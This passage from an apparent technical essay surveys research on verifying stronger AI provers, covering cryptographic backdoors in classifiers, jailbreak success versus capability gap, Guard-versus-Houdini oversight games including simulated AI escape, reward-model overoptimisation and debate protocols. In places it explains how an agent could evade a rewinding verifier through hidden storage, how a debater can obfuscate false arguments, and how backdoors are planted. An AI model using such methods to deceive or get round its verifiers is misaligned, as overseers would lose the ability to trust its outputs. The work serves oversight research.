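There is also a theoretical limit on what any red team can learn by testing a finished network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company can hide a backdoor in the model, then sell customers a service that changes a few digits of their applications so that the model always approves the loan. The bank can test the model as much as it likes without detecting the backdoor.

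One construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. The company adds a routine that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's decision. Otherwise the model behaves as before. The company holds the secret key, so it can turn any input into a signed one with a small change. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original.

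The guarantee requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography relies on the same assumption. Even a tester who can read the weights cannot find a triggering input efficiently, but they might notice that the model contains a signature check.

A further construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The company runs the standard training method on the correct data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. For one type of network, telling this distribution from the standard one would require solving a problem on unstructured lattices, a kind of problem for which Anthropic found no better attack in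 2026. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive in networks whose weights all change during training, as they do in language models.

When the signature construction is applied to a maths grader, the four-premise argument has true premises but a false conclusion, unless "no stronger" covers knowledge as well as computing power. A red team could fail in every attempt, and no efficient prover without the key could do better. But a deployed prover of the same size would get every false claim accepted if it had the key, which may be only a few dozen bytes long.

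The developer therefore needs evidence about how the grader was trained, as well as tests of the finished grader. Someone who trains the grader in-house, from known data and with trustworthy random numbers, has much less to fear than someone who downloads it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the training correctly, provided the proof also covers the random numbers. The customer can't rely on a few more steps of training to remove the signature backdoor, because the company can build it to persist through them.

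None of this shows that ordinary training produces flaws of the same kind. The theorems assume a trainer who deliberately designs the backdoor and keeps a key. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish backdoors from naturally occurring adversarial examples, which anyone might discover and use without a key.

Kaneko (2026) gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, which covers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, then a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't get into the model this way. In experiments on four language models, a simple secret rule became easier for attacker and defender together, while both stayed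 at chance on a cryptographically hard one. This result doesn't apply to the signature backdoor, because the trainer writes it directly into the model.

That makes a grader unlikely to acquire something like a signature check just by learning from experts' marks. But its accidental flaws may still be hard to find. The collisions in SHA-256 weren't planted, for example, yet nobody can find one. Kaneko's defender also starts with inputs that trigger the backdoor, whereas a red team whose attempts have all failed has none.

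## How false acceptance changes as provers get stronger

If the deployed prover is stronger than any red team, a developer can still test the verifier against several weaker provers and look for a trend. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong solutions from one prover, 2% from a prover with ten times the training budget, and 4% from one with a hundred times the budget. If the rate keeps doubling with each tenfold increase, the verifier will accept 8% of wrong solutions from a prover with a thousand times the budget.

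That 8% is a forecast of what will probably happen if the next prover resembles the earlier ones. A bound would rule out possibilities, for example by stating that no prover with up to a thousand times the budget gets more than 10% of its wrong solutions accepted. The three measurements are consistent with that bound, but they are equally consistent with a grader whose worst weakness can be found only by provers with 500 times the budget, in which case the rate could jump from 4% to 90%. A margin of error around the 8% usually covers only noise in the measurements and assumes that the shape of the curve is correct.

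### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how the success of a jailbreak depends on the strength of both the attacking model and the target model. The attacker corresponds to a prover here, and the target to a verifier.

Panfilov and colleagues tried four existing attack methods on more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets, and kept the highest success rate for each pair. They first retrained the attackers not to refuse the task. Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

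They measured strength by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. To compare scores, they converted each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and defined the capability gap δ as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For each target they then fitted a straight line relating δ to the log-odds of a successful attack. With *s* as the success rate, the median line was

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

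The strongest attacker scored about 62% on the exam. At that level, the line gives an attacker a success rate of 68% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, 9% against one that scores 80%, and 2% against one that scores 90%.

A version of the curve fitted to only one family of open models, Qwen2.5, also closely matched the success rates against newer reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. But four early Llama models from Meta were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. They suspect that unusually heavy safety training explains the difference. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

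A weak red team may therefore fail because of the capability gap, regardless of the verifier's quality. If a grader follows the median line and scores 70% on the exam, a red-team prover that scores 50% would succeed 9% of the time, while a deployed prover that scores 85% would succeed 68% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because fooling a grader is a different task from jailbreaking a model. In scalable oversight, the deployed prover is usually stronger than the verifier, so a red team weaker than the verifier tests the wrong part of the curve.

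The early Llama models were robust targets, resisting even attackers with much higher exam scores. A tester can recognise a grader this robust only by using provers at least as capable as the grader, because a weak prover would fail against an ordinary grader too.

The curve has other limits. It describes four attack methods, and the more effective ones succeeded across wider gaps, so a new method could shift the curve. A model trained to attack could be much more dangerous than its exam score suggests. The exam is also a rough measure of attacking skill, since success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science questions than with scores on the science and maths questions. Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless use the curve to forecast that human red teams will become less effective as models improve. They represent a person as an attacker that scores 89.8%, far above any attacker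 they tested, so the forecast assumes the gap has the same effect at that level.

### Ratings for overseers and their opponents

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which a "Guard" oversees and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent has about a 9% chance of winning. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and fitted curves to the results.

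They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model could play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once more intelligence no longer helped. A simple counting game showed this pattern. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21 can't lose. This is a bound that holds against opponents of any intelligence, and it follows from the rules rather than from the ratings.

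Nobody has a similar argument for the four more realistic games that Engels and colleagues studied, and the trends in those games differed. In Debate, where a judge chooses between two models arguing opposite answers, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. In Backdoor Code, where the Houdini hides a malicious change in a program, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard.

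In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis more often produced a change that worked, but their working changes were no more likely to escape the Guard's notice, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. If a test of a maths grader counted every failed attempt to write a plausible wrong solution as a success for the grader, its results could similarly reflect the prover's weakness rather than the grader's ability to spot errors.

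Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so three independent links that each succeed 80% of the time give a 51% chance of success overall. The table shows their estimates for a final model rated 400 points above the first overseer, using the best number of links for each game.

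| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

In Debate, a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so 51.7% is hardly better than no oversight. Random play almost never wins the other games.

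These percentages are forecasts from the fitted lines, since nobody ran the chains. They assume that the links are independent and that ratings keep rising in a straight line. The Houdinis were also ordinary models instructed to deceive, and training them for the task could lower the Guards' chances. Engels and colleagues describe the games as simplified and say the most important next step is to try the method in more realistic settings.

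### Selecting harder against a learned score

A prover that uses best-of-*n* sampling also becomes more dangerous as *n* grows, even if the model stays the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models, learned verifiers that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then used a small reward model to pick the best of *n* responses from a language model.

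As *n* grew, the true score of the chosen response first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The true score followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the responses away from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and more selection beyond that point makes the chosen response worse.

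Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to the data used to choose it. Still, *d* increases only from about 2.4 to 3.2 between those two values of *n*, so a sixtyfold increase in attempts extended the curve by about 30%.

They also found some evidence against the idea that a bigger prover is always worse for the verifier. When they replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the true score peaked at almost the same *d*, and the small reward model overrated the responses by almost the same amount. They compared only two sizes, and neither model was trying to deceive the reward model.

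A more recent study has both a bound and a fitted curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider an idealised setting where the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that no way of learning from *M* comparisons between responses can raise average quality by more than

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)),

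where *p* is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. They then fitted a curve of the same general shape to real language models, using up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

The theorem holds for every learning method, but it assumes idealised responses. The fitted curve describes real responses, though it isn't guaranteed to hold in the next experiment. Even the theorem wouldn't help a developer bound false acceptance, because it limits only the benefit of optimisation, not the harm.

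Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, ran a toy experiment in which the truth could be computed exactly. Each of 60 tasks had a hidden program of four instructions from a language with only six. The true reward of a candidate program was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. One selection method ran every candidate and kept the best. The other used a learned verifier, which scored a program by the instructions and adjacent pairs of instructions it contained, without running it.

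The table compares selection by execution with selection by a learned verifier as the number of candidates grew. With one candidate, both methods earned an average true reward of 0.079. Selection by execution reached 0.831 with 2,048 candidates. Under the learned verifier, the true reward peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, even though the verifier's score for the chosen program kept rising.

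| Candidates | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward under the learned verifier, as a share of the reward under execution | 100% | 64% | 40% | 31% | 13% |

The collapse in the small experiment did not recur in a larger one, which used a language with about 10 billion possible programs, although Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted that enough selection would defeat every learned verifier. Under a weak verifier, the true reward levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096. Under a stronger verifier, it was still rising at 4,096 candidates, where it reached 0.357. Even the stronger verifier achieved only 59% as much as selection by execution.

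Results with language models also depended on the strength of the verifier. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Python programs, and two models judged them without running them. With Haiku itself as the weaker judge, the true reward fell from 84% to 73% of what execution achieved as the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge, it fell from 86% to 82%, a decline small enough to be chance.

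Honest attempts were also harder for this pair of judges than attempts at deception. When Reddy M and Karmakar told a model to write subtly wrong programs, most of the programs were correct. They also picked, from 32 honest attempts at each problem, the program that the weaker judge overrated most. That judge overrated these programs by an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. A red team that only tells a model to deceive can therefore miss errors that selecting from many attempts would find.

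Reinforcement learning applied more pressure than selection from a few dozen attempts. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps against a fixed, simple learned verifier. The verifier's score rose from 0.442 to 0.615, while the true reward peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. In a second run, they executed 10% of the model's recent programs every 25 steps and then updated the verifier. The true reward ended at 0.397, compared with 0.460 when execution supplied every reward. These are single runs with a deliberately weak verifier, but they suggest that regularly checking a small share of outputs against the truth can prevent much of the decline.

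### How long a bounded claim lasts

A claim about provers up to a certain strength stops applying when a stronger one comes into use. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures strength partly by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year.

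Suppose the red team's prover has four times the time horizon of the deployed prover. If the developer keeps upgrading the deployed prover so that its time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will catch up in about seven months. Using a red-team prover with eight times the time horizon would give the developer only another 3.6 months.

Estimates of the pace also change. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period it covered and 130.8 days since 2023. At those rates, the fourfold margin would have lasted about thirteen months or about nine. A developer who sets an expiry date should therefore allow for faster progress than the latest estimate.

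Time horizon is also an imperfect measure of the ability to fool a verifier. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in the same round of tests. Progress on software may therefore overstate how quickly provers learn to argue well for false claims. But the result could also mean that models are improving faster at producing work than at judging arguments, which would leave verifiers further behind provers.

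The passage of time affects a soundness claim only if the prover can change. If a developer freezes both the deployed prover and the grader and accepts no solutions from outside, better models from other companies don't by themselves invalidate the claim.

Some arguments about whole AI systems already depend on bounded strength. Anthropic argued in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's assessment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". (Their review was relatively brief and relied only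 on Anthropic's own report.)

This argument is reasonable for a particular set of models. If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, it matters less whether anyone can show that it wouldn't try. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay just as good. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

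METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 97 days after the date the report covered. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have grown by about 85% in between. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

One remedy is to state in advance which later models a claim covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic did this in an earlier report on sabotage by arguing that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. The developer of a maths grader could say that the claim lapses once the deployed prover solves more than 90% of a set of new problems or its training compute doubles. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk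 should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet do this well for loss of control over AI, where risk is hard to bound confidently "even over a horizon of months".

A developer also needs a test that the deployed prover fails, because a model that solves every problem could be much stronger than the test can measure. Such tests are becoming labor-intensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work.

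### Retesting with each new model

Retesting the verifier whenever the prover changes lets developers measure the false acceptance rate instead of relying on a forecast. If they write down the rate they expect beforehand, as Gao and colleagues did with their formula, the new test also shows how well the old curve predicted the result. Several accurate forecasts in a row would justify somewhat more confidence in the next one, though they couldn't rule out a sudden change.

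False acceptance by the learned verifier that Milikic and colleagues used in place of Lean rose within a single training run. A developer who uses the verifier as a training signal should therefore also test it during training, since waiting for the next named model to test it again may be too long.

The main objection to this policy is that no stronger model exists to test the strongest one. The best available substitute is a copy of that model trained further as a red team, which may not attack as well as it can.

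People also still have to design much of the test. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. This suggests that a developer shouldn't leave the strongest model to decide what the test should cover. It doesn't show that models make poor red teams, because inventing evaluations is a broader task than attacking a known verifier, and AI agents have already invented effective attack algorithms.

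A developer who can't build a stronger prover can test a larger gap in strength by training a weaker verifier. Suppose the next prover will probably be 400 rating points above the current verifier, but today's best prover is only 200 points above it. The developer could use the same method to train a verifier that is 200 points weaker and test today's prover against it. This would reproduce the expected 400-point gap.

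This works if the gap in general ability alone determines the result, but the ratings in Engels and colleagues' games suggest it often doesn't. Suppose every 100 points of general ability add 100 points to a prover's rating in the game and only 50 to a verifier's. If both sides gain 200 points of general ability, the gap in general ability stays the same, but the prover's game rating rises 100 points more than the verifier's. A verifier that used to win half the time would win only 36% of the time. The developer can correct for this by measuring both rates on existing models, but has to assume they stay the same for a prover that nobody has built yet.

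## Protocols that are sound against provers of any strength

A developer does not need to know how strong a prover is if the verifier's checks work against every prover. The coin-tossing protocol and Freivalds' check of matrix products have this property. Researchers have extended the approach to long reviews, to answers from trained models, and to tasks that depend partly on human judgment. These protocols still rest on assumptions, but mostly about the task, the prover's machine or a second AI.

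### Adding up evidence from passed checks

Zhang and colleagues prove how much a verifier can conclude from a series of checks that each catch only some errors. Suppose a false claim passes any one check with probability at most *q*. The verifier starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q* for each passed check. It rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts once the value reaches 1/δ. With this rule, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does.

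The proof treats the evidence like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the evidence by 1/*q* with probability at most *q* and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the evidence does not grow on average. Since it starts at 1, it can reach 20 with probability at most 1/20, because a higher probability would push its average above 1. This bound holds even if the prover adapts its answers to earlier questions and the rounds are not independent.

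The conference schedule from earlier has 20 requirements, and δ = 0.05. The organiser checks one requirement at random in each round. If the schedule has a conflict, each check finds it with probability at least 1/20, so *q* is 0.95 and each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.053. The organiser accepts after 59 passes, when the evidence rises from 19.6 to 20.6 and crosses the threshold of 1/δ = 20.

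People also make mistakes when they check. If the organiser does each check correctly at least 90% of the time, a round catches a conflict with probability at least 0.9 × 1/20, or 4.5%. A schedule with a conflict then passes a round with probability at most 0.955, up from 0.95, so the organiser needs 66 passes. Mistakes affect true claims more, because a single mistake can cause a rejection. The theorem guarantees a conflict-free schedule only a 0.9⁶⁶ chance of acceptance, or about 0.1%.

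For this schedule, checking requirements at random is inefficient. An organiser who never made mistakes could find any conflict by checking all 20 requirements once. One who was 90% reliable could go through the list twice, using 40 checks and missing a conflict at most 1% of the time.

Random checks are worthwhile when a false claim is likely to fail each one. In Freivalds' check *q* is 1/2, so five passes are enough for δ = 0.05. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a person either runs five such checks on 20 by 20 matrices or multiplies the matrices directly with the same total effort. The five checks limit false acceptance to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for direct multiplication, because a long calculation gives the person more chances to make a mistake. These figures assume values for human reliability that nobody has measured. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as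 they assumed, it would also meet the 5% target.

The organiser may also want to follow up on suspicious answers. Zhang and colleagues allow this as long as some questions come from the random draw and the prover can't tell which ones. If a fifth of the questions are random, *q* rises to 0.99 and the organiser needs 299 passes, because the follow-up questions don't count towards the theorem's guarantee.

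### Why a learned checker rarely qualifies

The theorem would also cover a language model that judged each step of an argument, if its *q* held for every prover strategy and after every possible conversation. Developers usually measure an average error rate instead.

Suppose a checker passes 5% of false steps in a test, but always passes a false step that cites a made-up theorem in a confident tone. A developer who set *q* to 0.05 would multiply the evidence by 20 for each pass and accept a claim after a single check. A prover that cited made-up theorems this way would succeed every time. The true *q* for this checker is 1, so a pass should leave the evidence unchanged, and no number of passes would be enough to accept a claim.

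Such weaknesses are plausible. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that language models used as judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. They also mention methods that turn a model's scores into evidence by calibrating them on labelled data, but the guarantees these methods provide depend on how well the data represent later use.

The same standard applies to people. The organiser's 90% has to hold against a prover that gives accurate records but arranges them confusingly, and an average success rate across participants is not evidence that it does.

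### Models that prove their own answers

A developer can train the prover and use a hand-written program as the verifier. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces the verifier that the answer is right. People have to prove mathematically that the verifier is sound for every input and every prover, but the model only has to convince it on most inputs.

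They tested the idea on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, where a correct answer has a short proof. To prove that the answer for 30 and 42 is 6, a prover can show that 6 divides both and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so it can't be larger than 6. A prover that claimed 3 would have to write 3 as a sum of multiples of 30 and 42, but every such sum is a multiple of 6. A program that checks both facts about the claimed answer will therefore reject every wrong answer, however capable the prover is.

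Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.7 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000. An ordinary model gave the right answer 99.8% of the time but gave no proof. They trained another model to imitate transcripts of conversations in which the verifier had accepted. This model gave the right answer 98.8% of the time and proved its answer 60.3% of the time. Adding intermediate steps to the transcripts raised the proof rate to 96.7%.

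The first self-proving model therefore gave a right answer but no valid proof on more than a third of inputs. This is a failure of completeness. The user loses some correct answers, but poor training can't make the verifier accept wrong ones. A learned grader offers no such protection, because a gap in the training data can lead it to accept wrong answers.

The method requires a task where someone can define the right answer precisely and write a sound verifier, such as arithmetic or formal proofs in Lean. It doesn't cover legal contracts, where a clause is acceptable if a competent lawyer would approve it.

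### Oracles and relativization

Computer scientists can represent the lawyer's judgment as an oracle, a source that answers questions without revealing how it gets the answers. An oracle could also be a large database. The task then becomes a computation that follows known rules but sometimes queries the oracle, and the verifier tries to check the result with far fewer queries of its own.

A protocol relativizes if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. The theorem that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof does not relativize. Its protocol uses a complete mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has such a description of a lawyer's judgment. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes.

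No protocol with an efficient verifier can work for every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose a computation makes 1,000 yes-or-no queries to an oracle and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. A prover can reverse the output by lying about one answer, and a verifier that checks 100 of the answers against the oracle has a 10% chance of finding the lie. To be nearly certain of finding it, the verifier would have to check nearly all of the answers.

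Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. (Here ε no longer means the probability of false acceptance.) Suppose the output is the majority answer, and 700 of the oracle's 1,000 answers are yes. To change the output to no, a prover has to falsify at least 200 answers. If the verifier picks 30 of the claimed answers at random and asks the oracle the same questions, the probability that it finds no false answers is at most about 0.8³⁰, or 0.1%.

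That calculation holds only if the prover settles on all 1,000 answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could answer truthfully on the ones the verifier checked and lie on the rest. Chen and colleagues give two ways to prevent this, one with statistical soundness and one with computational soundness.

In the computational version, the prover stores every question and answer from the computation in a hash tree and sends the verifier the root. It then uses Kilian's argument system to prove that a record with this root leads to the claimed output. The verifier opens 2/ε random entries and compares them with the oracle's answers. If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false, the verifier misses all of them with probability at most 1/*e*², about 14%, and it can repeat the protocol to lower this error. A prover that could find collisions in the hash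 function could change its record after seeing which entries the verifier chose.

The statistical version needs no hash function. The prover sends a checksum, a short summary that distinguishes the record from any other sufficiently similar one. The prover also gives interactive proofs that the record is close to a valid one. If some questions depend on earlier answers, the protocol needs a separate proof for each layer of questions.

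This greatly increases the verifier's work. Part of that work grows with the product of ε, the number of oracle questions and the depth of the computation (the length of its longest chain of steps). For a million questions, ε = 0.1 and a depth of 100, that product is 10 million, before other factors. The verifier still asks the oracle few questions, so the protocol could save an expert's time even when it uses a lot of computer time.

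Chen and colleagues also give a computational protocol for oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so querying the oracle at one random point catches nearly every lie. A standard construction can put a database into this form, but no one has suggested that a lawyer's judgment has it.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues observe that a developer who runs the prover can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, with the model having no memory of the first. A verifier normally can't do this.

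Restoring the prover to the same state before each question keeps it to one set of answers without a hash function. Suppose the prover has finished its record and the verifier wants entries 17 and 403. The verifier asks for entry 17, restores the prover to its state before that question, and asks for entry 403. The restored prover never received the first question, so its reply about entry 403 can't depend on it. So the prover has only one possible reply for each entry, as if it had written the whole record down in advance.

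The prover computes an encoded record of the oracle's answers and every step in the computation. The verifier rewinds the prover to read a few positions in the record and checks that the record leads to the claimed output. The encoding spreads any error in the non-oracle steps over many positions, so reading a few is enough to detect it. The verifier then samples about 1.8/ε oracle answers and checks them itself.

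Guan and colleagues prove that, for a robust computation, an honest prover always succeeds, while a cheating prover with unlimited computing power succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the protocol 26 times lowers this probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. After the verifier has read the description of the computation once, its remaining work depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε.

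| Protocol | Sound against | What fixes the prover's record | Approximate number of oracle questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, statistical | Every prover | Checksums and extra interactive proofs | Layers of questions × 1/ε |
| Chen and colleagues, computational | Efficient provers | A hash tree | 1/ε |
| Guan and colleagues | Every prover that the verifier can fully rewind | Restoring a saved state | 1/ε |

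Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a classifier that received only six nonzero pixels of an image and classified 59.4% of such views correctly. The computation ran the classifier on up to 67 million different views of one image and output whether most of them supported a given digit.

With a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the verifier asked the oracle a median of about 76 questions for computations of all sizes, because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. The prover would have to falsify about 31% of the answers to support a false output, so the chance that all 76 questions miss a falsified answer is 0.69⁷⁶, or about 2⁻⁴¹. For the largest computation, the verifier took an eighth as long as direct evaluation, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

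This shows that the protocol runs and that the resources it uses grow as predicted, but the task didn't need a prover. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, anyone could estimate a majority by sampling about as many views and counting. They also chose images for which the computation was robust, and didn't count the resources needed to save and restore the prover. A large model's state takes time and memory to copy, and the protocol restores it before every question.

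In another experiment, Guan and colleagues replaced the hash commitments in a fast existing argument system with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the speedup came from limiting how many times a prover can try to cheat. A cheater who runs the prover on its own machine can retry in private until a false proof passes, so designers aim for about 128 bits of security. A prover under the verifier's control gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees any failure, so Guan and colleagues consider 40 bits enough.

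### When the prover keeps notes

The guarantee fails if a cheating prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, if the prover is an agent that can write to a file, it can save the verifier's question about entry 17 and its own reply. After the verifier restores the model, the agent can read the file and choose a reply about entry 403 that fits the earlier one. It no longer has to keep to one record, so it can tell the truth wherever the verifier checks.

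The verifier therefore has to restore everything that can affect the prover's replies, including its files, its random numbers and any other program it can contact. Even a clock could help the prover cheat, because the prover could use the time since the snapshot to answer early and late questions differently.

This assumption is easier to work with than a limit on the prover's ability, because engineers can list and close the channels out of a machine, but nobody can list all the arguments that might fool a grader. However, a more capable model may be better at finding a channel the engineers missed, so soundness could still depend on the prover's strength. The protocol is also unsuitable for a model that outsiders run on their own computers.

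### Debate with an honest opponent

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI provers argue for different answers and a weaker verifier decides between them. The original theory gave the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater wins with roughly the computation needed to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. "Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the verifier are efficient. The verifier needs only a constant number of human judgments, however long the computation is.

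Suppose debater A claims that none of the 10,000 passages in a contract is faulty, when exactly one is. Debater B points to the faulty passage, and a lawyer reads only that one. Without B, a verifier that checked 100 random passages would find the fault 1% of the time. Debate doesn't need the computation to be robust, because an honest opponent can find the one wrong answer that changes the result.

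Human judges also disagree and change their minds, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocols to oracles whose answers are partly random. They formalised the theorem for this extension in Lean.

The definition of soundness covers every possible A, but only when B follows the honest strategy. Chen and colleagues criticise this assumption, pointing out that debate needs two models with equal abilities, the right incentives for both, and at least one that tells the truth. The 2018 proposal acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If both models come from the same training process, a flaw that makes A dishonest could also make B stay silent, in which case the theorem gives no protection.

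Some experimental evidence supports having an opponent. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which human and AI judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes with the single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge step by step. This argument can be extremely long. In recursive debate, debater A splits a claim into a few smaller claims, debater B picks one to challenge, and A splits that one, until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The debaters only have to write out one branch of the argument.

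A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are too hard to check. Suppose *N* is the product of two very large primes, and A claims that *N* is prime. A divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *N* into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of *N*. B can run a quick test that shows *N* isn't prime, so B knows that one of these subclaims is false. But finding the false one requires locating a factor, which no publicly known method can do in practice for numbers this large. If B guesses which subclaim is false, A wins 99.9% of the time.

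A doesn't need to know the factors either. The false claim survives here because B, the honest debater, has limited computing power. If B's power were unlimited, it would factor *N*. A developer who measured only how good A was at deception would miss the problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that such arguments emerged naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

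### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in that paper changes what the opponent has to do. The prover, Alice, splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the example with 1,000 ranges, Bob can give each subclaim a probability of 99.9%. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor, so on average she gains nothing by disputing any of these probabilities. Bob can therefore defeat the false argument without finding the factor.

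The same move also defeats some true arguments. Suppose *N* is prime and Alice uses the same 1,000 ranges. Bob can again say 99.9% for each. He is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point each time, but those small errors add up to the difference between a prime and a composite number. The protocol can't distinguish this true argument from the false one, so it rejects both.

An honest Alice is sure to win only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. She needs only one, but for some true claims she may not be able to find one efficiently. For a large piece of software, she might have to supply enough tests that the code would probably still be right even if Bob doubted each test a little.

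The protocol needs stability only for completeness. An honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice even without stability. The paper's current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in the earlier preprint's main theorem. The error came from the preprint's definition of stability, which used the probability of each subclaim given the others. The new definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

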